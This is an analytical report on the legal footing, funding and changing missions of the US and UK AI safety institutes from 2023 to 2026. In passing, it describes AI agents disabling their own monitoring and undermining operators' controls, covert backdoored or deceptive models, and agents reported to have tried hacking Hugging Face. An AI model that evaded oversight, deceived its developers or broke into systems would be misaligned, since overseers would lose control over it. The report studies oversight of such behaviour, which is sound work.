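# How far the lack of a founding statute explains the changed mission of the US and UK AI safety institutes

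## The two institutes and the claim about their missing statutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies the risks of the most capable AI models, mainly by testing them. The British and American institutes both date from early November 2023, when the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Neither country's legislature voted on them. British ministers set theirs up inside a government department, and the US Commerce Department set one up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement science and technical standards.

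Both institutes still exist under new names. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both countries dropped "safety" from the name within a year of a change of government, and the officials responsible talked about national security and, in Washington, about innovation. An obvious explanation is that a minister can change an institute that an earlier minister created without legislation. It is harder to say how much of the change this explains and whether a law would have prevented it.

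### What an AI safety institute does

The institutes' core activity is model evaluation. A developer gives an institute's staff access to a model, often before its release, and the staff measure its dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Access comes through a voluntary testing agreement, a contract from which the developer can withdraw. A year after President Biden's executive order on AI, the U.S. Department of Commerce listed among the order's results agreements on research, testing and evaluation with leading AI companies, and one completed test of an advanced model before its release. NIST has also reported joint work by the two institutes, including a pre-deployment test conducted while both still had "safety" in their names and a later exercise under the names UK AISI and CAISI.

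A developer's consent to an evaluation matters less for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run their published parameters. Developers who keep their parameters private can decline. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026, and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

Institutes also research safeguards. The AI Security Institute describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It says that it develops and tests mitigations, which are measures that make a dangerous behaviour rarer or less harmful.

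In October 2026 the American institute also published guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), setting out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes practices that include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming containment before AI agents resume work, and notifying the government.

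Neither institute can compel anyone, so neither can demand a model, delay a release or fine a developer. NIST's web page for the US centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes both its agreements with developers and the standards it helps industry to write as "voluntary". British ministers used similar language at the start, when they spoke of companies agreeing to partner with the institute in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The nearest thing to leverage is probably government purchasing. CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluation at the procurement stage. Otherwise its influence depends on companies wanting the tests and on what the government of the day wants tested.

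### Statute and executive action

A statute is a law that the legislature passes, and only the legislature can repeal or amend it. An executive action is a decision that a president, minister or department makes under powers they already hold, and a successor can reverse it without the legislature.

American AI policy offers an example of each. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, has its own chapter in the federal code and has remained in force through two changes of president. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 lasted less than fifteen months. CounselStack's copy of the chapter includes a note beneath the Act that describes the order in the past tense.

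The boundary is even clearer in a more recent executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which was issued on 29 September and gave the American institute its latest name. The full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. President Trump told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in correspondence, websites, reports and "other non-statutory documents", and only as far as the law permits. The old term stays in the Act of 2020 until Congress removes it.

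The line is less visible in Britain, because ministers can create a body inside a department without anything as formal as an executive order. The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is a command paper, which a minister presents to Parliament without asking for it to be enacted.

### The British institute, 2023 to 2026

- April 2023: Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Markson, in *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*, calls it a government start-up for evaluating the risks of frontier models, the most advanced of these. Ian Hogarth became its chair in June, and in September it took the name Frontier AI Taskforce.
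- 26 October 2023: Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute. The date comes from Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the responsible secretary of state, Michelle Donelan, to a House of Lords committee.
- 2 November 2023: The institute launched, with Hogarth as chair.
- July 2024: Labour won the general election, and Keir Starmer became prime minister.
- 14 February 2025: Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced the new name, AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference.
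- July 2026: Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office.

The government said at the launch that the institute put the taskforce "on a permanent footing", and Donelan's letter refers to "a more permanent structure". These phrases stated ministers' intent and had no law behind them. The lack of a statute had also let ministers move quickly, from a new taskforce to a launched institute in about seven months, and change the job on the way. According to Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, only the taskforce's safety research and evaluations went to the institute, while the department kept the work of finding new uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capabilities. The institute therefore began with a narrower purpose than the taskforce. The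 UK government's *AI Safety Institute* gives that purpose as minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI.

Sources disagree on when the name changed. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) gives January 2025, but Kyle (2025) is the better authority. In a letter of 24 February to the chair of the Commons science committee, he said he had announced the change in Munich on 14 February. Ministers formally notified both Houses on the day of the letter through a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), which informed members but put nothing to a vote.

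The July 2026 move is harder to explain by a hostile successor, since Burnham and Starmer belong to the same party. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* mentions the institute in part of one sentence, and the same reorganisation also moved recruitment, pensions and the government car service. The Institute for Government, a think tank, regards most of the break-up of DSIT as a return to the arrangements before Sunak created that department in 2023. Labour had enlarged DSIT on taking office in 2024. BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* lists the transfer of the Government Digital Service to DSIT among Labour's first decisions. British prime ministers routinely rearrange departments, and the bodies inside them move too. There was some continuity of people. Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) reports that Burnham gave the new cabinet-level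 AI post to Kanishka Narayan, whose junior brief under Starmer had already included the institute.

### The American institute, 2023 to 2026

- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- 1 November 2023: Gina Raimondo, his commerce secretary, announced the US AISI at Bletchley Park, as Sandle and Shepardson (2023), in *US to launch its own AI safety institute*, reported for Reuters.
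- Early 2024: Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer.
- January 2025: Trump returned to office and revoked his predecessor's order.
- 3 June 2025: Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the US AISI would become CAISI.
- Autumn 2026: After Trump's order of 29 September on the term "Super Intelligence", CAISI became CAISSI. The new name was in use by mid-October.

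Some press reports date the American institute's founding to 2024, and NIST's own wording helps explain why. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, NIST's bulletin on Kelly's appointment, says in one sentence that the institute "will be established" and in a later one that it "was established" at Biden's direction. But in *At the Direction of President Biden*, the announcement that accompanied Raimondo's speech, the U.S. Department of Commerce had already committed itself to creating the institute through NIST. A year after Biden's order, the department reported that it had "established, staffed and stood up" the body. The founding decision therefore dates from November 2023 and the leadership from 2024, so the institute had worked under its first director for only about a year when the presidency changed hands.

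The US AISI did not close when the order that had prompted it was revoked. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December order, ties the revocation to Trump's Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025. Lutnick announced CAISI more than four months later, on 3 June according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The US AISI kept operating in between, so the revoked order cannot have been its only support.

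The two American name changes also differ in kind. Lutnick presented the first as a reform, and in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The second followed from an order about vocabulary across the executive branch. NIST's published task list for CAISSI is nearly word for word the one Commerce issued for CAISI in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

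### The work at stake

Renaming an institute would matter little if its work continued, so the claim needs a definition of that work. Catastrophic-risk functions are the testing of advanced models for mass-casualty chemical, biological or cyber capability and for loss of human control, together with research on preventing these. In a chemical or biological test, evaluators might check whether a model can get an untrained person past the steps where an attempt to make a nerve agent or culture a pathogen would normally fail. For cyber capability, they might put a model in a replica of a power company's network and see whether it can reach the controls unaided. For loss of control, they might give an AI agent a task and a limit, and see whether it switches off its own monitoring to get the task done. The ten incident practices of October 2026 are an example of preventive work, since they concern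 agents that act without instruction and undermine the controls their operators have set.

Plenty of the institutes' work falls outside this definition. When Kyle renamed the British institute, it also gained a criminal misuse team, which the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presents as a partnership with the Home Office. His letter mentions fraud and child sexual abuse material, which are grave crimes but not mass-casualty risks. The American list includes assessing international AI competition and securing American dominance of technical standards. An institute could therefore grow while its catastrophic-risk functions shrank, and its headcount or budget alone would not show this.

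Official descriptions of the institutes' work still include many of the same risks. Kyle's letter lists chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. NIST's page for CAISSI lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks its evaluations will focus on. Loss of human control is not among those three examples, although the October practices deal with it. A task list is weak evidence about daily work because it doesn't show how many people do each task.

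### The exposure claim and the protection claim

The argument about missing statutes combines two claims that need different evidence. The exposure claim is that, because no statute fixed the institutes' purpose, new governments were able to change it and did. The protection claim is the counterfactual that a statute, such as the bills before Congress in 2024, would have kept the catastrophic-risk functions going whoever held office.

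Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, supports something close to the exposure claim. At a hearing in January 2026 he announced a bill to establish CAISI in statute, as it so far rests on executive action. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that it is "unhealthy" for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", and that the government needs something with a long-term mission. Yet he also said that the institute had had "many of the same functions" under both presidents. His case for a law is about future continuity and does not depend on anything having been lost in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, took a similar view when the first new name came out. In the group's post, MacKenzie quotes a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

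If they are right, the institutes were exposed to change but little came of it, at least for the catastrophic-risk functions. The word "exposed" blurs the difference between being open to a change and undergoing one. The changes of 2026 blur it further, because both came from governments whose own party was already in power, and a body without a statute is as open to change by the current government as by the next one.

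The protection claim can be wrong even if the exposure claim is entirely right. Congress could have passed a law that created the institute, gave it a duty to develop standards and let the commerce secretary choose what to test. Lutnick could then have issued much the same task list in June 2025. This is plausible, because the administration that removed "safety" from the name also favours a statute. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same hearing that codifying CAISI was an important part of the administration's AI agenda, and that the centre should focus on standards. Such a statute would make the institute harder to abolish but might not protect tests of weapons capability. It could also make it harder for a later president to widen a narrow mission.

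The protection claim could also be true even if the missing statute did not cause the changes of 2025. A law that listed tests for biological, chemical and cyber capability as duties, and funded them, might well have bound any commerce secretary. But the changes might have come from a shift in what politicians of all parties wanted from AI policy, which could have influenced a legislature as easily as a minister.

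## What legal authority the institutes have, and what a statute would add

Both claims depend on how much law already stood behind the institutes. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* accurately gives the usual answer for the American one, that it "lacks a formal authorization from Congress". No act of Congress creates the institute by name, and NIST's page for CAISI cites no statute for any of its tasks. But the phrase "absence of statutory authorization" wrongly suggests that no law supports the institute at all. Congress gave NIST its general powers, told it in 2020 to work on AI risk, and has paid for the institute in three successive fiscal years. How exposed the institute was depends on what those laws require a commerce secretary to do.

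### Powers that Congress had already given NIST

NIST's founding law, the NIST Act, dates back to 1901. It lets the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, carry out research on measurement, help industry agree on standards, and sign contracts and cooperative research agreements. These powers cover most of what an AI safety institute does. A developer that signs a voluntary testing agreement consents to the test, so the government needs only the ordinary power to sign agreements and employ people who can do the measuring. The institute would have needed an act of Congress from the start to demand models or fine developers.

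The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 is more specific. Congress passed it as part of that year's defence bill, the NDAA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. *CIV*, a summary of the Act posted on a forum, says section 5301 expands NIST's mission to include frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI, and requires a risk management framework that sets out how to assess whether an AI system is trustworthy. The Act makes these duties by saying NIST "shall" carry them out, but says only that it "may" carry out supporting activities, including research on measuring AI systems.

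Section 5301 does not mention chemical or biological weapons, or loss of human control. A commerce secretary could therefore probably end every test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent without breaking the law, though telling NIST to stop all work on AI standards would break it. The law permits work on catastrophic risk but does not require it, and this is the best legal support for the claim that the lack of a founding statute left the mission exposed to change.

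A bill introduced in August would amend the NIST Act to explicitly authorize NIST's director to conduct certain AI assessments (OurCongress, *H.R. 10180*, 2026). Congress often writes into law a power that an agency is already using, so the bill doesn't show that NIST's existing assessments were unlawful.

### Why an office can be lawful without its own law

Congress usually gives functions to a cabinet secretary, who delegates them to officials and groups those officials into offices. Many federal offices exist only because a secretary or agency head set them up. The US institute is one of these, though it has an unusually high profile.

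Its funding comes separately. An authorization can create a body and set its duties, and it can cap the amount Congress may later provide. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one year at a time. NIST's appropriation comes in the annual act for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies, which the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) describes.

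In principle Congress authorizes first and appropriates second. A rule of the House of Representatives discourages members from appropriating money for purposes that no law has authorized, but the House can waive the rule, and an appropriation is valid once enacted. Congress has funded veterans' medical care for decades although the authorization of that funding ran out in the late 1990s. NIST's AI work supplies a smaller case. The 2020 Act set funding ceilings for it only through fiscal 2025, and Congress went on to direct at least $55 million to it for fiscal 2026. (The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had meanwhile set broader totals for NIST as a whole.)

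Congress can fund a body that has no authorization of its own, but authorizing a body does not guarantee it money. H.R. 8516, a 2026 bill, would write the American institute into the 2020 Act, according to the text Congress published. In Bill Sponsor's copy, the founding clause opens with "Subject to the availability of appropriations". If Congress did not provide the money, NIST's director could legally leave the centre unstaffed.

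### What fell with Biden's order

Executive Order 14110 told the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, to write guidelines for safe AI and create benchmarks for evaluating capabilities that could cause harm, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The order did not name an AI safety institute, but Raimondo announced one two days later to do this work. The order also required the developers of the largest models to report on their training runs and safety tests. A voluntary institute could not have required this, but the order invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct parts of private industry.

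Trump revoked the order, along with many others, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and to suspend or revise anything that conflicted with the new policy.

The revocation immediately ended the president's instructions to NIST and removed the basis for the reporting requirement, which Commerce had proposed as a regulation but not yet made final. NIST kept its powers under the two acts and the money Congress had voted. The testing agreements stayed in force because they were contracts between developers and NIST. The institute survived the revocation because its legal basis remained.

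While the order was in force, a commerce secretary who dropped the work on biosecurity benchmarks would have been defying the president. After the revocation, neither the president nor any statute required that work, which left the secretary a great deal of discretion.

### The American money, year by year

According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Congress gave the American institute $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. Together, these years run from October 2023 to September 2026.

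The $10 million figure first appears in the appropriations bill for fiscal 2024, which Congress passed in March of that year, four months after Raimondo's announcement. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First of Its Kind Funding*, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, promised "up to $10 million" to establish the US AISI and called it a down payment. Democrats Maria Cantwell and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds welcomed the same line in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, but described it as "$10 million in initial funding", without "up to". Congress therefore had some part in the institute, since it voted money to set one up, with support from both parties.

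For fiscal 2025, Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution for these agencies instead of a new appropriations bill, broadly extending the previous year's funding and conditions. So when Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, the only enacted wording about its money was very likely that of March 2024, which used the name US AI Safety Institute.

The wording for fiscal 2026 is in an explanatory statement, which sets out how the appropriations committees expect agencies to divide the sums in an act. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes it: "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for expanding that work through CAISI. Reports of this differ, as the senators' did. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* describes the $10 million as a maximum, while *House Letter FY27 NIST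 CAISI Funding* (2026), which members of Congress sent to the appropriations committees in April, refers to $10 million "allocated" to the centre.

The wording matters legally because "no less than" sets a minimum and "up to" sets a maximum. Commerce could have spent $2 million on CAISI and $53 million on other AI work at NIST and still complied with the statement, though there is no sign that it divided the money this way.

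The act itself, as printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives NIST $1,249,239,000 for the "necessary expenses" of its research and services. That provision does not mention the centre, whose $10 million would be less than one percent of the sum. Section 4 gives the explanatory statement the same effect as the statement that normally accompanies a bill agreed between the two chambers. Agencies take such statements seriously because the same committees decide their funding for the next year, but the statements are not law.

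Congress made another figure binding in the same paragraph of the act. It provided that $405,331,366 of NIST's money "shall be made available" for a list of local projects that members had requested, in the amounts the statement gives, and barred NIST from transferring this money to any other purpose. That protection covers nearly a third of the account but not the AI centre's funding.

The Supreme Court ruled on a similar case in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). In the 1980s the Indian Health Service, a federal agency, used lump-sum funding to run a clinical programme for disabled children in the Southwest. Congress knew of the programme but had never authorized it or appropriated money to it by name. The agency ended the clinical services in 1985, and families sued. The justices held unanimously that courts could not review the decision, because a lump sum leaves the agency to decide how to divide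 the money among lawful purposes. A commerce secretary who moved the institute's money to another part of NIST's AI work could rely on the same reasoning.

The one restraint on the secretary comes from the appropriations act. Section 505, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), limits reprogramming, which means moving money within an account to a use other than the planned one. An agency must give the appropriations committees of both chambers 30 days' notice before it spends money through a reprogramming that eliminates a programme, relocates an office, "reorganizes or renames offices, programs, or activities", or cuts a programme's funding or staff by 5 percent. According to Federal Budget IQ, the explanatory statement also calls for the committees' approval before an agency reduces any programme that the statement lists, and for 45 days' notice of job cuts.

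So even an office without its own authorization has some protection against a change of name, but not much. Section 505 requires only notice to the committees, which cannot legally veto the change. It applies to reprogrammed money, so an official could argue that renaming an office moves no funds and needs no notice. Earlier versions of the act also contained the clause, and the continuing resolution carried the previous year's conditions forward, so Commerce probably owed the committees some notice in June 2025 as well. It is even less clear whether the change to CAISSI required notice, because Trump issued his order on 29 September 2026, the day before the fiscal year covered by the clause ended.

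The institute's one other source of money was the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to lend agencies money for technology projects. Agencies normally repay the loans over several years. The fund's board awarded about $10 million for the institute in 2024, so officials, not Congress, decided to fund the institute this way. A loan also gives only temporary help, because the repayments come out of later budgets.

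Ten million dollars is a small budget for this work, according to the people now responsible for it. Kratsios told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that government struggles to recruit people who could earn far more in industry. Obernolte put the need at "closer to $100 million a year".

### The British institute and ministers' general powers

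The British institute has no legal existence apart from the department that houses it. Its staff are civil servants, and the contracts it makes are the department's.

Common law lets British ministers, acting for the Crown, do many of the things a private person can do, such as hiring staff, signing agreements and publishing reports, as long as no statute forbids it and it doesn't infringe anyone's rights. Running an institute that tests models by consent easily falls within this power. The Science and Technology Act 1965 also lets ministers fund scientific research, which probably covers the institute's research grants. So in Britain too, "no statute" means that no statute deals specifically with the institute.

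Parliament approves the money each year through Supply and Appropriation Acts, which grant sums to departments under broad headings, so an institute inside a department doesn't need a heading of its own. Under a convention that the Treasury and the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee agreed in 1932, a lasting and expensive government function ought to have its own legislation. Like the US House of Representatives' rule about unauthorized appropriations, the convention embarrasses a government more than it binds one. It also doesn't cover ordinary staff and running costs.

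No law required Kyle to notify Parliament of the new name in February 2025, and he made his written statement as a customary courtesy. The transfer to the Cabinet Office was just as easy, because moving a team of civil servants takes a prime minister's decision and an adjustment to two budgets. A formal order is usually needed to transfer powers that a statute gives to a named minister.

A statute would also protect an institute's mission less in Britain than in the United States. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, and the House of Lords can delay most bills for only about a year, so ministers can usually get a law amended. A US president generally needs both chambers of Congress to change a law, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. A clause that could last for decades in the United States could last for only one session of Parliament in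 Britain. It would still have some effect in Britain, because the minister would have to defend the change in debate and to backbenchers who might object.

### What a statute can fix

Codifying the institutes could mean very different things, depending on which of these points the law covers.

- Existence. If the law says that an official "shall" establish and maintain the body, only another law can abolish it. The legislature can still leave it without money.
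- Name. A name in statute governs legal documents, and officials have ways around it in daily use. In September 2025 Trump authorized the Department of Defense, whose name is in statute, to call itself the Department of War as a secondary title.
- Duties. "Shall" creates an obligation and "may" creates a choice. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 16 June, has an example of the latter: the commerce secretary "may conduct a study" on moving the centre elsewhere in the department. The next week's version, also from the House Science Committee (2026), requires the secretary to send Congress the study within 30 days, but only if there is one. A law can also forbid things. H.R. 9363 would bar the centre from regulating or enforcing anything, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.
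- Funding ceiling. An authorization can name a yearly amount, and the appropriators may then provide less. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, and the Great American AI Act, a draft bill, would authorize $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* traces the $20 million to a House rule that stops new bills from exceeding a limit set by the appropriations committee, and argues that more money alone might not give the centre enough authority.
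- Place in government. A law can put the body inside NIST, or make it a separate agency, and so stop a minister from moving it. In June 2025 the matter was up to Lutnick, and NIST (2025) told its staff that the centre would "continue to operate within NIST".
- Choice of director. The law can say who appoints the director, set qualifications or a fixed term, or require a vote of the Senate. It can try to limit dismissal, though the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect senior officials from a president.
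- Duty to publish. A law can require reports by a set date, with exceptions for secrets. NIST still publishes the institute's guidance under its newest name, but no law about the institute obliges it to.
- Sunset clause. The law can expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The National AI Initiative, the coordinating programme that the 2020 Act created, ends ten years after the Act became law, in January 2031. A sunset clause forces a fresh debate, and it also lets opponents end a programme by doing nothing.

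The wording of a duty matters more than its presence, because the wording helps determine whether anyone can enforce it. American courts will order an agency to act only when a law requires a discrete, definite action, as the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). A duty to "evaluate risks from advanced AI" is too general to meet that standard. A duty to test the most capable models every year for help with biological weapons, and to report to Congress by 1 March, comes much closer. Even then, it would be hard to find anyone with the right to sue over a missed test. Congressional committees and auditors would do most of the enforcement. They can question a secretary in public and withhold money, but they can't run the tests themselves.

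### Five changes, with and without a statute

A minister who thinks the institute spends too much time on unlikely disasters might want to rename it, narrow its mission, stop its publications, replace its director or close it. The last column assumes a law that explicitly covers each action.

| What the minister wants | American institute now | British institute now | With a statute that covers the point |
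|---|---|---|---|
| Rename it | Announce the new name; give the appropriations committees 30 days' notice if the change reprograms money | Announce the new name; by custom, tell Parliament | Ask the legislature to amend the law, or use a second name in public and keep the legal one on paper |
| Narrow its mission | Issue a new task list; keep NIST working on the AI standards and risk framework that the 2020 Act requires | Issue a new remit | Ask the legislature to remove any task under "shall"; drop any task under "may" at will |
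| Stop its publications | Tell staff to stop | Tell staff to stop | Keep publishing whatever the law requires by a set date; stop the rest |
| Replace its director | Appoint someone else, within civil service rules | Appoint someone else, within civil service rules | Usually the same, unless the law sets a term, limits dismissal or requires a vote |
| Close it | Move its staff and money elsewhere in NIST after 30 days' notice to the committees | Move or release its staff; by custom, tell Parliament | Ask the legislature to repeal the law |

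A founding statute would make the most difference to closure. A minister can now close either institute in weeks, but would need a majority in the legislature if a statute had established it. A statute would make the least difference to who serves as director, because a minister can normally replace the director either way. A director who shares the minister's view can then make many of the other changes the minister wants from inside the institute.

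The row on narrowing the mission matters most for the catastrophic-risk functions, and the result there depends almost entirely on how the statute is drafted. A minister could satisfy a duty to evaluate "risks to national security" with tests of cyber capability and reports on Chinese models, and assign nobody to loss of control. Listing each kind of test under "shall" would prevent this, but the minister would still decide how many people did the work unless Congress also set minimum funding.

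## What changed at the American institute, and whether it was mission drift

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had wide legal freedom to change the American institute, but he could use that freedom to rename it without changing its work. Mission drift is a lasting shift in a body's actual work away from the purpose its founders gave it, so a new name alone does not count.

Mission drift is also different from losing money or independence. An institute that loses half its budget and runs half as many tests of the same kinds has shrunk, but it is still doing the work it was founded for. An institute loses independence when outsiders decide what its staff test and publish. This often leads to drift, but not always. If the White House took over the institute and ordered twice as many tests for biological weapons risks, the institute would be less independent but no further from its founding purpose.

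The US AISI's founding purpose was wider than catastrophic risk. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* lists the tasks the institute took on from Biden's order, which included guidance on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and on watermarking AI-made content so that people can recognise it. The institute could therefore drift from its founding purpose, for example by giving up watermarking, without any loss to its work on catastrophic risk.

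The evidence on both questions falls into five categories: the institute's name, written mandate, work, staff and money, and independence. Only its work can establish mission drift. The other four are clues to drift or possible causes of it.

### The view that little changed

Several people who follow the institute closely think its job has stayed the same. Representative Obernolte said it had "many of the same functions" under both presidents. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed CAISI in June 2025 as a continuation because it would still look for security vulnerabilities and evaluate domestic and foreign models. His group added that NIST's work on frontier AI had begun in Trump's first term. A few weeks earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* had reported that a draft press release gave the body "largely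 the same responsibilities". In the summer of 2026, two sources told Transformer that CAISI was continuing frontier model testing and research as it had under Biden.

Carson responded to Lutnick's announcement the week it came out, so he was judging a plan. Obernolte spoke in January 2026, before the White House had removed a director or halted a publication. Transformer's sources knew about those events, which makes them the best witnesses of the four, but they describe the testing, not who controls it.

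### The name

The name change is the weakest evidence of mission drift. In May 2025 officials planned to call the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios, so they nearly kept the word "safety". The draft release with that name listed much the same tasks as the final release, which suggests that officials chose the name and the tasks separately. Still, dropping the word probably shows what Lutnick wanted to be seen to care about.

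We can infer even less from the change to CAISSI, because agencies across the government changed their vocabulary at the same time. NIST last edited its general topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump's order. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, now describes its AI grants under the heading *Super Intelligence*.

### The written mandate

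The US AISI published a strategic vision in May 2024. Lutnick issued his statement on CAISI in June 2025, and NIST's CAISI page carried the current task list in November 2026.

| Subject | US AISI strategic vision, May 2024 | Commerce statement on CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI page, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Help industry with testing and research for "harnessing and securing" commercial AI | Same, with "SI" for "AI" |
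| Partners | Industry, civil society and foreign governments | Industry first, then defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Same |
| Testing | Test advanced models for potential and emerging risks | Test for risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones | Same |
| Guidance | Write guidelines on evaluating models and reducing their risks | Write guidelines on measuring and improving security; help industry with voluntary standards | Same, without naming NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner |
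| Rival countries' models | No separate goal | Assess their capabilities, their spread, their security flaws and any foreign influence through them | Same |
| Work abroad | Coordinate with other countries' safety institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology; secure US dominance of standards | Same |

Almost all of the change in mission came in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce kept voluntary testing agreements, guidelines, and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It dropped civil society and the allied institutes as partners, and it added rival countries' models and the contest over standards to the institute's work. The mandate then stayed the same, even though the institute lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing for a time. The NIST page of November 2026 shows no sign of either event. Neither the 2025 task list nor the current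 one includes publishing results.

The strongest argument for drift in the mandate comes from Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*. Oduro, a policy manager at the research group Data & Society, contrasts CAISI's role as "industry's primary point of contact" with the US AISI's promise to work with academia and civil society. The US AISI had a consortium of more than 200 organisations, including unions and nonprofits, so civil society had a place in the institute that it could lose. But by her own account, the narrowing began much earlier. At the workshop in November 2023 that began the institute's work, NIST proposed a working group on "Society and Technology", which later became one on "Safety & Security". Oduro asked at the workshop that every group consider discrimination, but NIST did not take this up.

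The turn toward national security also began under Biden. In April 2024, Raimondo hired Paul Christiano as head of AI safety to oversee evaluations that addressed national security concerns (Cooper 2024, *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*). The phrase that Oduro objects to also has a precedent under Biden, who signed a national security memorandum in October 2024 that made the US AISI the government's primary point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing.

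That memorandum also shows that the institute's written remit on catastrophic risk did narrow. Biden told the institute to test whether models could help with cyber-attacks and with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts autonomously, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. Lutnick's list leaves out the autonomous risks. Its closest task to loss of control covers "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems, so it would not cover an American model that deceived its own developer.

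How much the omission matters depends on the word "demonstrable". The list introduces the cyber, biological and chemical risks with "such as", so staff may add others, but only if someone can demonstrate them. In June 2025 an official could easily have dismissed loss of control as speculation. That became harder in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The wording now allows work on loss of control but does not require it. The White House had also allowed for some of this work in July 2025, when its AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI join a research programme on controlling AI systems, led by the Pentagon's research agency.

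In March 2025, before Lutnick's statement, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members of the consortium a revised research agreement. It no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of them, and it asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". NIST also cut passages about tracing and labelling AI-made content. Those passages reflected tasks in Biden's order, so their removal is good evidence of a move away from the founding purpose. The revision is much weaker evidence of a change in the catastrophic-risk functions, because the agreement governed what outside members contributed, while the institute's own staff tested advanced models under separate contracts with developers.

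### The events of 2025 and 2026

The institute's position was uncertain from the first weeks of Trump's second term. Elizabeth Kelly, who had signed the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, left in early February 2025, and CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reported that the administration's plans for the institute were unclear. The institute had no place at the international AI summit in Paris that month. Axios reported that it narrowly escaped deep cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office. The rest of 2025 was calmer after the institute became CAISI in June.

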